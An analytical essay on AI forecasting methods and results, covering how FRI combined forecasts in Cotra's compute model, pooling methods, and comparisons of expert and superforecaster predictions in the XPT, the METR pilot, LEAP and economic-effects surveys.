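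Matching low answers with low answers and high with high can even reverse the low and high cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a range of 1 to 100 for an efficiency gain by 2024 and 10 to 300 for the gain by 2030. The low answers imply tenfold growth between those years, while the high answers imply threefold growth.

The matching is harmless for the 2050 levels, because the growth rates reproduce the answers forecasters gave for that year, but it causes problems when a model extends those rates to 2100. Under FRI's matching, the high spending path in 2100 is about 150 times the low one. With a correlation of 0.5, the 90% range for 2100 would span a factor of about 2,000.

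### Setting every input to its extreme

FRI's most aggressive and most conservative runs of Cotra's model set chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to their extremes all at once. Even if each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the range between the two outputs generally has a more than 90% chance of containing the true output.

If the three questions are independent, the chance that all three answers fall in their favourable 5% tails is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. The chance that affordable effective compute exceeds the aggressive case is higher, because very high spending could make up for ordinary chip prices. That chance is about one in 460 if the three inputs contribute equal uncertainty and each follows a bell curve when measured in orders of magnitude.

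The same assumptions give the coverage of the whole range. The extreme case lies 3 × 1.645 standard deviations of a single input from the centre, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times that of a single input. The range therefore covers:

- 99.6% if the inputs are independent,
- 96% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5,
- 90% if the inputs are perfectly correlated.

With independent inputs, a true 90% range for effective compute would be only 58% as wide, measured in orders of magnitude.

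Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, which they say is rarely justified. Here, some parameters could be positively correlated and others negatively. If AI becomes very profitable, companies will probably spend more on training and on research into better algorithms, but their demand could also raise the price of chips.

FRI's range for the model's results has two errors that partly cancel out. Combining the extremes makes it too wide, and matching percentiles across years makes it too narrow, especially for dates after 2050. Nobody can say what its real coverage is without the correlations, so the figures of 7% and 32% for TAI by 2050 are best read as a test of how sensitive the model is to its inputs. FRI could instead have drawn the inputs at random from distributions with plausible correlations, which would have given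 a single probability for each year.

### Ways of combining the forecasts

A group's forecasts can be combined into one distribution in several ways, and in the five-person example the choice changes the answer completely:

| Method | 5th to 95th percentile (billions of dollars) | Chance of a cost above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 to 10 | Less than one in a million |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 1.2 to 710 | 38% |
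| Geometric mean of the distributions | 6.3 to 63 | 1.1% |
| Average of the quantiles, in orders of magnitude | 6.3 to 63 | 1.1% |
| Average of the quantiles, in dollars | 41 to 406 | 64% |

**The median** gives a good single best guess. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. To combine whole distributions, one can take the median forecast at each percentile or the median probability at each value. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) cites a proof by Hora and colleagues that both methods give the same curve. The median-percentile interval is therefore a real 90% interval of a combined distribution, but at each end it ignores everyone except the forecaster in the middle. *Context-dependent representation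 of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) describes the median as the most extreme form of trimming.

**The arithmetic mean of probabilities**, or linear pool, treats each forecast as a possible account of the future and keeps the disagreement between them. Its main weakness is that the combined distribution can be too wide. If the forecasters' distributions differ but each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they predict, the pool will be underconfident.

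**The geometric mean of odds** gives much more influence to forecasters who consider an outcome nearly impossible. In the example, the three low forecasters each put the chance of a cost above $100 billion at about one in 2.5 million, while the other two put it at 95%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 0.05%. Combining the full distributions geometrically and then adding up the probability above $100 billion gives 1.1%, so the result depends on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. The linear pool gives 38% either way.

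*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that this logarithmic pooling usually does better than linear pooling on real data. It makes sense when people have different evidence. If one person has good reason to rule out the first of three possibilities and another the second, the third should become very likely, and logarithmic pooling reflects this. But a very low probability can also come from overconfidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of two experts who give 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%.

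**Averaging quantiles** means averaging everyone's 5th percentiles, then their medians, and so on. The result is narrower than the linear pool because the linear pool gets extra spread from disagreement about the mean, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. So moving the two high forecasters up by another factor of a thousand would not change the average's width in orders of magnitude.

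The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argued for averaging quantiles, using economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and Taylor and Meng found studies of electricity prices that favoured each method. Cooke used 49 studies in which experts also answered questions with known answers, and tested whether the true values fell within the stated percentiles as often as they should. Quantile averages failed at the 5% significance level in 28 studies, and equally weighted linear pools failed in two. Only 26% of the 530 individual experts passed. The linear pool's extra width is an advantage when most individuals are overconfident.

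The best method also depends on why the forecasters disagree. Howerton and colleagues simulated an outbreak with four models, two of which assumed that immunity wears off. For total cases, one of the peaks in the quantile average's distribution fell between the two groups' predictions, and the linear pool did better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the number of cases at the outbreak's peak, the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate was the average of those estimates, the quantile average did better on 71% of outcomes.

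Forecasts of a compute requirement or a long-run training budget look more like the first case. Someone who expects a $3 billion run and someone who expects a $300 billion run probably disagree about what AI will be able to do and what it will be worth. The geometric mean of their forecasts, $30 billion, describes a future that neither finds likely.

The linear pool is therefore the best default for a quantity spread over many orders of magnitude. It also gives the same result whether the analyst works in dollars or in orders of magnitude. Averaging quantiles, by contrast, puts the middle of the example at $20 billion when done in orders of magnitude and $128 billion when done in dollars. If a few answers look like mistakes, an analyst can drop the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging. Shandross and colleagues report that a trimmed linear pool performed best for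 longer-term Covid predictions, where the models tended to be overconfident. In the five-person example, dropping one probability at each end barely changes the range, which becomes $1.2 billion to $650 billion.

The median of the pooled distribution can also serve as the central estimate. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that the median of a combined distribution predicted better than the combined medians of the individual experts. In the example, the pooled distribution has a median of $6.2 billion, while the individual medians combine to $3.2 billion. Calculating a linear pool requires each person's answers and an assumption about the shape of each distribution between those answers. FRI collected five percentiles from every forecaster, which is enough to approximate the pool reasonably well, but the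 group medians alone are not enough.

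## Are experts' ranges wider than superforecasters', and why?

In the XPT, experts gave a wider range than superforecasters for growth in spending and a narrower one for algorithmic progress. For the date of advanced AI, the superforecasters' range covered more years, but the experts' range was wider when measured as the ratio of the longest wait to the shortest. Hadshar is therefore right to say only that the range in expert inputs "tends to be larger".

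These ranges are all median-percentile intervals, so they show how unsure a typical member of each group was, not how much the members disagreed. The growth rates below come from Hadshar's comparison with Epoch AI's model, and the dates come from Hadshar's overview of the tournament's AI timelines. "Experts" means all three kinds of expert combined.

| Quantity | Experts | Superforecasters | Wider range |
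|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending, 2024–2050 | 5.7% to 19.5% | 6.4% to 11% | Experts |
| Algorithmic progress, 2024–2030 (OOM a year) | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.20 | Superforecasters |
| Date of advanced AI | 2029 to 2097 (68 years) | 2035 to 2120 (85 years) | Superforecasters |
| Wait for advanced AI, counted from 2022 | 7 to 75 years (11-fold) | 13 to 98 years (7.5-fold) | Experts |

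### Spending, algorithms and chip prices

With the same starting budget, spending in 2050 would be 24 times as high under the experts' high growth rate as under their low one. For the superforecasters, it would be three times as high. The two groups' low rates are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference in width comes from their high rates.

These are ranges for growth, and a group can be unsure about the budget in a given year without being unsure about growth. Because FRI matched low answers for 2024 with low answers for 2050, and high with high,

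width of the 2050 range = width of the 2024 range × width of the growth range

where each width is the high figure divided by the low one. For the superforecasters, that is 7 × 3, or about 20, which matches their range of $50 million to $1 billion for 2050. The experts' range for 2050 must span a factor of at least 24, because no range for 2024 can span a factor of less than one. If their range for 2024 was as wide as the superforecasters', the factor is about 170. So the experts' wider range for spending isn't a product of the way FRI calculated growth.

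The same formula makes the exception for algorithmic progress less certain. The superforecasters' growth range is wider on any scale. Their high rate gives 4.6 times as much improvement between 2024 and 2030 as their low rate, compared with 3 times for the experts. Their halving times run from 1.5 to 3.4 years, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the experts. But if the experts' 2024 range was just over 1.5 times as wide as the superforecasters', their 2030 range was also wider.

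The superforecasters' extra width for algorithms is at the bottom, where some forecasts were partly about how rarely anyone would update the reference table.

The superforecasters' range for chip prices in 2050 spanned a factor of almost 400. Hadshar's runs of Cotra's model give some indication of how the experts compare. With each group's most aggressive inputs, the model's chance of TAI by 2050 is 19 percentage points higher for the experts. In that part of the model's probability curve, a tenfold increase in affordable compute adds six or seven points, so the experts' inputs must allow about three orders of magnitude more compute.

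Faster growth in spending accounts for about 0.8 of those. Algorithms add almost nothing, because both groups' fast rates of progress reach the model's caps by about 2050. The rest must come from a bigger starting budget or cheaper chips, so the optimistic ends of the experts' ranges for these two inputs, taken together, were well beyond the superforecasters'. This is consistent with experts giving wider ranges, but also with experts being more optimistic throughout.

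### The date of advanced AI

The median date for a system that passes FRI's four tests of advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters (32 to 34 answered) and 2046 among experts (23 or 24 answered).

Whether it is better to compare the ranges in years or as ratios depends on what the forecasters were unsure about. Ratios make sense if they know roughly how much more compute AI needs but not how fast compute will grow, because halving the growth rate doubles the wait. If they are instead unsure how much compute is needed but know how fast it will grow, years are the better scale. Suppose two groups each give a range of ten orders of magnitude for the compute requirement. A group that expects effective compute to grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year will give a range of 20 years, and one that expects 0.3 will give a range of about 33 years. The superforecasters expected slower growth in spending,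 so their range in years could be wider even if they were no less sure about the technology.

The shape of the answers is a reason to compare the ranges as ratios rather than in years. In years, both ranges are lopsided. The superforecasters' range extends 25 years below their median and 60 years above it, and the experts' extends 17 years below and 51 above. As ratios, both are nearly even. The superforecasters' median wait is 2.9 times their shortest, and their longest is 2.6 times their median. For experts, the ratios are 3.4 and 3.1. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale would therefore describe either group's answers quite well, and on that scale the experts' range is about 17% wider.

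However, a change of only a few years at the early end of the experts' range would remove that difference. If their median 5th percentile had been 2032 instead of 2029, their range would also have spanned a factor of 7.5.

### Disagreement within the groups

Hadshar also reports how much the standard deviation of forecasters' central estimates changed over the tournament, which is a measure of between-forecaster spread:

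| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | −38% | +35% |
| Will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | −42% | +207% |

Superforecasters moved closer together on both questions, while domain experts moved further apart. If both groups had started with the same spread, the domain experts' final spread would have been 2.2 times the superforecasters' on the first question and 5.3 times on the second. But they may have started with different spreads, so the percentage changes alone don't show which group disagreed more at the end.

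The domain experts' figures also depend on very few people, nine for the date question and five for the Bostrom question. If five people answered 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%, and the last then changed their answer to 17%, the standard deviation would roughly triple and the median would stay at 7%. The superforecasters' figures come from around 30 people on each question, so they deserve more trust.

The spread between forecasters can also change without the published ranges getting wider or narrower. For example, superforecasters could come to agree more closely on 2060 while each still gave a range of 85 years.

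### Possible reasons for the difference

Small samples make the comparison noisy but don't favour either group, since chance could just as easily have made the experts' range too narrow as too wide. The important question is whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. If individual answers at each end of the range have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and the errors in the group medians are independent, then with 17 experts and 31 superforecasters the difference between the groups' growth ranges would have a standard error of about 0.38 orders of magnitude.

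The actual difference for spending is 0.91 orders of magnitude over 26 years, which would be hard to explain by chance. For algorithms it is only 0.18 orders of magnitude over six years, so the one clear exception to Hadshar's rule could easily be noise. The spending result is weaker if people disagreed more about 2050 than about 2024, as they probably did. If the standard deviation for 2050 was one order of magnitude, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors.

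Another possible reason is that the expert group mixed several fields, though mixing fields often doesn't widen an interval that runs from the median low answer to the median high answer. Suppose three AI specialists each give a budget range of $50 million to $500 million, three general existential-risk experts each give $20 million to $200 million, and three climate experts each give $5 million to $50 million. The median low answer is $20 million and the median high answer is $200 million. That interval spans a factor of ten, the same as each person's own range, although the nine ranges together span a factor of a hundred.

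When experts from one field expect less spending than the others, they lower both ends of the range. Mixing fields widens the range only if the added experts are less sure themselves, or if some people lower the low end while others raise the high end. A climate scientist, for example, might well be less sure about AI budgets than an AI researcher. For the date of advanced AI, though, mixing fields slightly narrowed the range, from 2029 to 2100 for the nine AI domain experts alone to 2029 to 2097 with the other 14 or 15 experts added.

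The most convincing explanation for the difference on spending is that more of the experts took seriously the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth. One forecaster wrote that AI would be responsible for a large fraction of world GDP by 2050, so very large spending would make sense. Experts were also more likely to have encountered this idea before. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, where explosive growth from AI is a familiar topic, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

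A scenario like this raises the 95th percentile much more if the forecaster gives it more than a 5% chance. For example, a forecaster might start with an ordinary forecast for 2050 that has a median of $300 million and a 95th percentile of $1 billion, then add a small chance of an explosion in which the largest experiment costs over $100 billion. A 2.75% chance raises the 95th percentile only to about $1.3 billion, while a 10% chance raises it to more than $100 billion. The 5th percentile hardly moves in either case.

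The two groups were on opposite sides of that threshold. In the tournament, the median chance of economic growth above 15% in some year by 2100 was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. Not all of that 19% falls before 2050, so the growth forecasts don't exactly match the spending question. Still, the difference between them explains why the experts' ranges are wider almost entirely at the top, which small samples and mixed fields don't explain. It also explains why experts didn't give a wider range for algorithmic progress, since FRI asked only about image classifiers up to 2030.

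If this explanation is right, the groups' ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile should be much more similar, because a scenario with a 10% probability barely affects them. FRI collected those percentiles and has released the raw forecasts, so an analyst could check this.

Convergence within teams could also have narrowed the superforecasters' ranges. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may be less subject to groupthink than domain experts, but the superforecasters' estimates were the ones that moved together. That isn't necessarily groupthink, because people who share good evidence should also end up closer to each other. FRI also rewarded people for predicting others' forecasts, which gave everyone a reason to find out what the others thought. For convergence to explain the narrower ranges, each superforecaster's own range must have shrunk during the discussions. Analysts could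 check this in the raw data by comparing the same people's 5th and 95th percentiles at the start and at the end.

Superforecasters also have more practice at calibration, which could make their ranges either wider or narrower than experts'. Forecasters who learn that they have been overconfident will widen their ranges, so practice alone would tend to make superforecasters' ranges wider. But practice could also teach them which narrow ranges they can defend. Superforecasters built their records largely by giving probabilities for events a few months away. Giving percentiles for a budget in 2050 is a different task, and only outcomes can show whether the skill carries over.

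### Do the ranges contain the truth often enough?

A wide range is a fault only if it is wider than the evidence warrants. If the experts' range for growth in spending is right, a range as narrow as the superforecasters' would contain the truth at most about 43% of the time, assuming that growth measured in orders of magnitude follows a bell curve. If the superforecasters' range is right, the experts' range is almost three times as wide as it should be. We can't tell from the widths alone which group made the mistake.

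Only about a quarter of the experts in Cooke's studies passed his calibration test, which suggests that experts' ranges are more often too narrow than too wide. This is a reason not to assume that the XPT's experts were too unsure. It is weaker evidence about superforecasters, because organisers choose them for their accuracy, while the people in Cooke's studies were specialists in many subjects.

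A few outcomes from the XPT can be checked against each group's range. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. The actual date was therefore earlier than the superforecasters' 5th percentile but inside the domain experts' 90% range. Both groups gave the results on three language-model benchmarks a probability of at least 7%, so those results were probably inside both groups' ranges.

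One miss in four is weak evidence against the superforecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 34% chance of missing at least one of four independent questions, and these were not independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy across the 38 questions with known outcomes. Those questions covered several fields and many were about unlikely events, so this doesn't show that the two groups' ranges for compute are equally good.

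Whether chip prices are outside the superforecasters' range depends on how one measures them. Hadshar found that an Epoch AI estimate for 2023, about 4e18 FLOP per dollar, was already outside their 90% range for 2024. Epoch AI's interactive model gives about 4e17 for the same year, which is just inside the range. Epoch AI's two estimates differ by a factor of ten, so even a well-calibrated forecaster needs a wide range to allow for different methods of calculation.

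A wider range also doesn't help much if all of it is too low or too high. Even the experts' high estimate of growth in spending, 19.5% a year, is far below 34%, the low end of the range Epoch AI derived from past trends. If spending keeps growing at anything like its historical pace, both groups' ranges will be too low.

To judge width and position together, forecasters can use the interval score, for which lower is better. For a 90% range, it is

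score = width + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside the range

Moving one end of the range outwards by a year always adds one penalty point, but removes 20 if the true answer lies further out. This improves the expected score only if the chance of that is above 5%, so forecasters do best by giving their honest 5th and 95th percentiles.

For the date of advanced AI, the scores would be:

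| Advanced AI arrives in | Experts, in years | Superforecasters, in years | Experts, in OOM of waiting time | Superforecasters, in OOM of waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 68 | 185 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 2050 | 68 | 85 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2110 | 328 | 85 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The experts score better on both scales if advanced AI arrives in 2030, and the superforecasters score better on both if it arrives in 2110. For 2050, which group scores better depends on the scale, but the differences are small compared with the penalty for a range that misses the arrival date. These scores depend much more on the experts' earlier start and the superforecasters' later end than on which group gave the wider range.

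## Do experts always expect faster progress than superforecasters?

No, although experts in the 2022 tournament generally expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did. By 2026, the two groups in FRI's expert panel gave similar answers to most questions, and the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. Which group appears to expect faster progress depends on the question, the year and the experts FRI recruited.

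### The gap in 2022

The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists shows the gap at three dates. These are the medians Hadshar reports:

| Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI domain experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups disagreed mostly about timing. The gap between superforecasters and all experts is 25 percentage points for 2050 but only about 10 for 2100. If the superforecasters' probability rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches the experts' 2050 figure in about 2073.

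AI domain experts gave almost the same answer for 2050 as experts in general, partly because five of the 12 to 15 experts were domain experts. But the 23 domain experts who answered FRI's exit survey also expected no faster progress than experts as a whole. Specialising in AI therefore doesn't seem to explain why the XPT's experts expected faster progress than superforecasters.

The teams' written arguments were much like those about compute. Some forecasters pointed to impressive recent progress and thought the scaling laws might hold. Others thought that AGI would need new breakthroughs, that the last part of the problem might be the hardest, or that people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil had a poor record of predicting AI. Forecasters also argued that war could speed up development by starting an arms race, or slow it down. The written arguments don't show which points persuaded experts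 and which persuaded superforecasters.

### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot survey, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did. METR, an organisation that tests how much work AI systems can do on their own, ran the survey with FRI. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast.

METR and FRI invited experts who had done technical research in machine learning or had experience forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had research experience in machine learning. METR acknowledges that they are not a representative sample of AI experts.

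METR used effective compute to turn "three times as fast" into something people could forecast. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

METR defines the growth between two models as how many times as much compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. The team would have had about three months to adapt those algorithms.

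Deciding when two models have the same performance is difficult. Earlier research often compared how well models predict text, but this misses improvements from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into, for example, a model that reasons through problems. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value. Participants therefore had to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology, and METR saw signs in their comments that some had understood the concepts differently.

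The deadline was also tight, because the last two-year period that counts starts at the beginning of 2027. If progress in 2027 continued at the 2018–2024 rate, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much and that post-training was the part most likely to speed up. This matters for compute-based forecasts because the other parts would have to accelerate by much more than a factor of three for total growth to triple. If physical compute accounted for half of past growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and keeps growing at the same rate, everything else would have to improve five times as fast to triple the total growth rate.

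#### What would change their minds

METR also asked how likely the acceleration would be if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects that take a month, the median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. This condition narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters gave a higher forecast.

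The experts' median hardly moves, possibly because they already expected AI to reach this milestone. Judging by their medians, the superforecasters were probably less confident. Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI reaches the milestone, can give the milestone at most a 44% chance (8/18). This is only a rough guide because it treats the group's medians as one person's answers.

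METR concludes that finding out whether AI can do these projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The medians support this only if AI succeeds. If AI fails, the superforecasters' probability should fall below 8%, while the experts' probability could stay near 20% or fall almost to zero, depending on how sure they had been that AI would succeed.

Neither group would learn much from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected such scores by 2027. One participant suspected that developers would train their models to do well on the test, even if unintentionally. Another thought that speeding up research depends on novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench doesn't measure well.

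The groups disagreed about a third milestone. The experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

#### Acceleration and its consequences

The groups disagreed much more about what AI would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. These medians differed by at least a factor of 36, compared with 2.5 for the acceleration itself.

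Telling participants to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close this gap. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started so low that theirs barely changed in absolute terms.

In their explanations, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether such an acceleration meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

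There were 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed these medians considerably. The gap on extreme events is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between these two groups, but the gap between 20% and 8% is much weaker evidence of one.

### Where the gap disappears

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a much larger source of comparisons. It consists of more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

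The first three rows below come from a survey in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two come from a survey in November and December 2025, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
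|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Capacity of hyperscale data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 |

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast event occurs when most LEAP panellists agree that such a system exists.

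Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this would happen before 2100, and the years in the table assume that it does. Someone whose answers matched the experts' medians would therefore not reach an overall probability of 50% until about 2057. The three-year difference between the groups is small compared with the experts' middle 50% range, which runs from 2039 to 2065.

The task-length forecasts use METR's measure, which rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. At the start of the survey, AI could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Both groups expected that length to more than double by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Reaching eight hours would then take just over one more doubling, but the superforecasters' median date for it is two years later and the experts' is four years later. Both groups' medians therefore imply an abrupt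 slowdown after 2026, with a sharper one for the experts.

#### Data centres and compute

The data-centre question is the one most like the compute questions in the XPT. The International Energy Agency estimates that hyperscale data centres, which it defines as those with at least 100 MW of capacity, had a total capacity of 36 GW in 2024. The median expert expected this to grow 2.6-fold by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster 2.4-fold, a difference of 0.03 orders of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the two medians as statistically indistinguishable.

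However, experts and superforecasters who agree about electricity could still disagree about training compute. The FLOP a data centre can provide also depends on how efficient its chips are, and developers use only part of that capacity to train models. A single developer's largest training run could grow much faster or slower than the world's total capacity.

Similar medians can also have different reasons behind them. Some panellists attributed data centre construction to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring companies much higher revenue without more staff. People with these two views might forecast the same capacity for 2030 but give very different forecasts for 2040.

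Across the LEAP surveys up to the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters usually predicted similar progress, but experts tended to predict more when the two groups disagreed. The 2026 answers on AGI and eight-hour tasks are exceptions to the second finding.

#### Superforecasters have moved more

The gap is smaller partly because superforecasters raised their expectations more than experts did. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

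Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This roughly halved the gap in nine months. Changes in the panel's membership can't explain the narrowing, because the comparison follows the same people.

Disagreement within each group is often larger than the gap between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. On a difficult programming benchmark, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

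### Economists and AI specialists

"Expert" can also mean someone who studies AI's effects rather than the technology itself. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

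The table gives the average probability of moderate or rapid progress and the median forecasts for the other questions. The average probability comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% |
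| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI in 2050, if progress is rapid | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| AI's share of US electricity in 2050, if progress is rapid | 15% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

How superforecasters compared with experts varied across the five rows. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious about AI capabilities than both economists and AI experts. If progress is rapid, they expected more economic growth than economists did, but less than AI experts did. They agreed with the AI experts on electricity, and their forecasts for the use of AI at work were far below everyone else's.

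The differences between the groups are also small compared with the differences within them. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17% to 60%, and the middle half of the superforecasters gave it 30% to 66%.

Karger and colleagues also divided the variance of the economists' pooled forecast of growth to 2030 into four parts:

- 78.7% comes from each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
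- 16.1% comes from disagreement about growth within a scenario.
- 4.9% comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- 0.3% comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs more care, because the method counts disagreement about AI only to the extent that it changes expected growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, a difference so small that even strong disagreement about which scenario will happen adds little to the variance in growth. The economists did disagree a lot about that, with the middle 50% of their probabilities for the slow scenario ranging from 17% to 60%.

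Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists who both assumed rapid progress may have imagined different levels of AI capability, in which case some of their disagreement about AI would appear as disagreement about economics. They think this effect is small because the participants' comments suggest that most understood the scenarios in similar ways.

### How recruitment decides who counts as an expert

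The studies drew their experts from very different groups. Many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism, and METR sought out people who already forecast AI progress for its pilot. Karger and colleagues instead selected AI specialists at random from the research and engineering staff of AI companies, and recruited policy specialists from think tanks' staff lists.

These choices probably affect the results a good deal. The XPT's experts gave a median chance of 19% that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2100. When the AI experts recruited by Karger and colleagues assumed rapid AI progress, their median 90th percentile forecast for yearly US growth in 2045–2049 was still just 9.3%. The questions cover different places, periods and lengths of time, so they don't measure the same belief. Still, the XPT's experts would very likely have given higher answers about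 a world where AI had surpassed people at most tasks twenty years earlier.

Timing is another possible explanation, because FRI ran the XPT before the release of ChatGPT and the other studies after it. But the METR pilot and the late-2025 LEAP survey took place within months of each other, and only the pilot found a large gap. Those two surveys differed in both their questions and their experts, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more. FRI could find out by giving the same compute questions to LEAP's experts and to experts like those in the XPT.

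Careful sampling doesn't guarantee a representative group either. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. FRI contacted 54 superforecasters through existing connections, and 38 (70%) completed it. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and region, which made little difference to the main results. They could not correct for interest in AI, which seems likely to influence who completes such a long survey.

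Selection affects the superforecasters too. They come mostly from one US government forecasting tournament and the platform Good Judgment Open, so a new study with new experts may still use many of the same superforecasters. If those forecasters have unusual views on AI, repeating the comparison won't reveal it.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts, compares five types of expert and concludes that each has different weaknesses. All five had moved their forecasts for AGI to earlier dates in recent years.

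### Why discussion rarely closes the gap

The XPT's participants argued for four months without changing each other's minds much. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked together to find out why.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned group through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI chose people for their opposing views, the size of the gap between them isn't evidence of how much experts and superforecasters differ in general. The project is more useful for its account of why the gap lasted.

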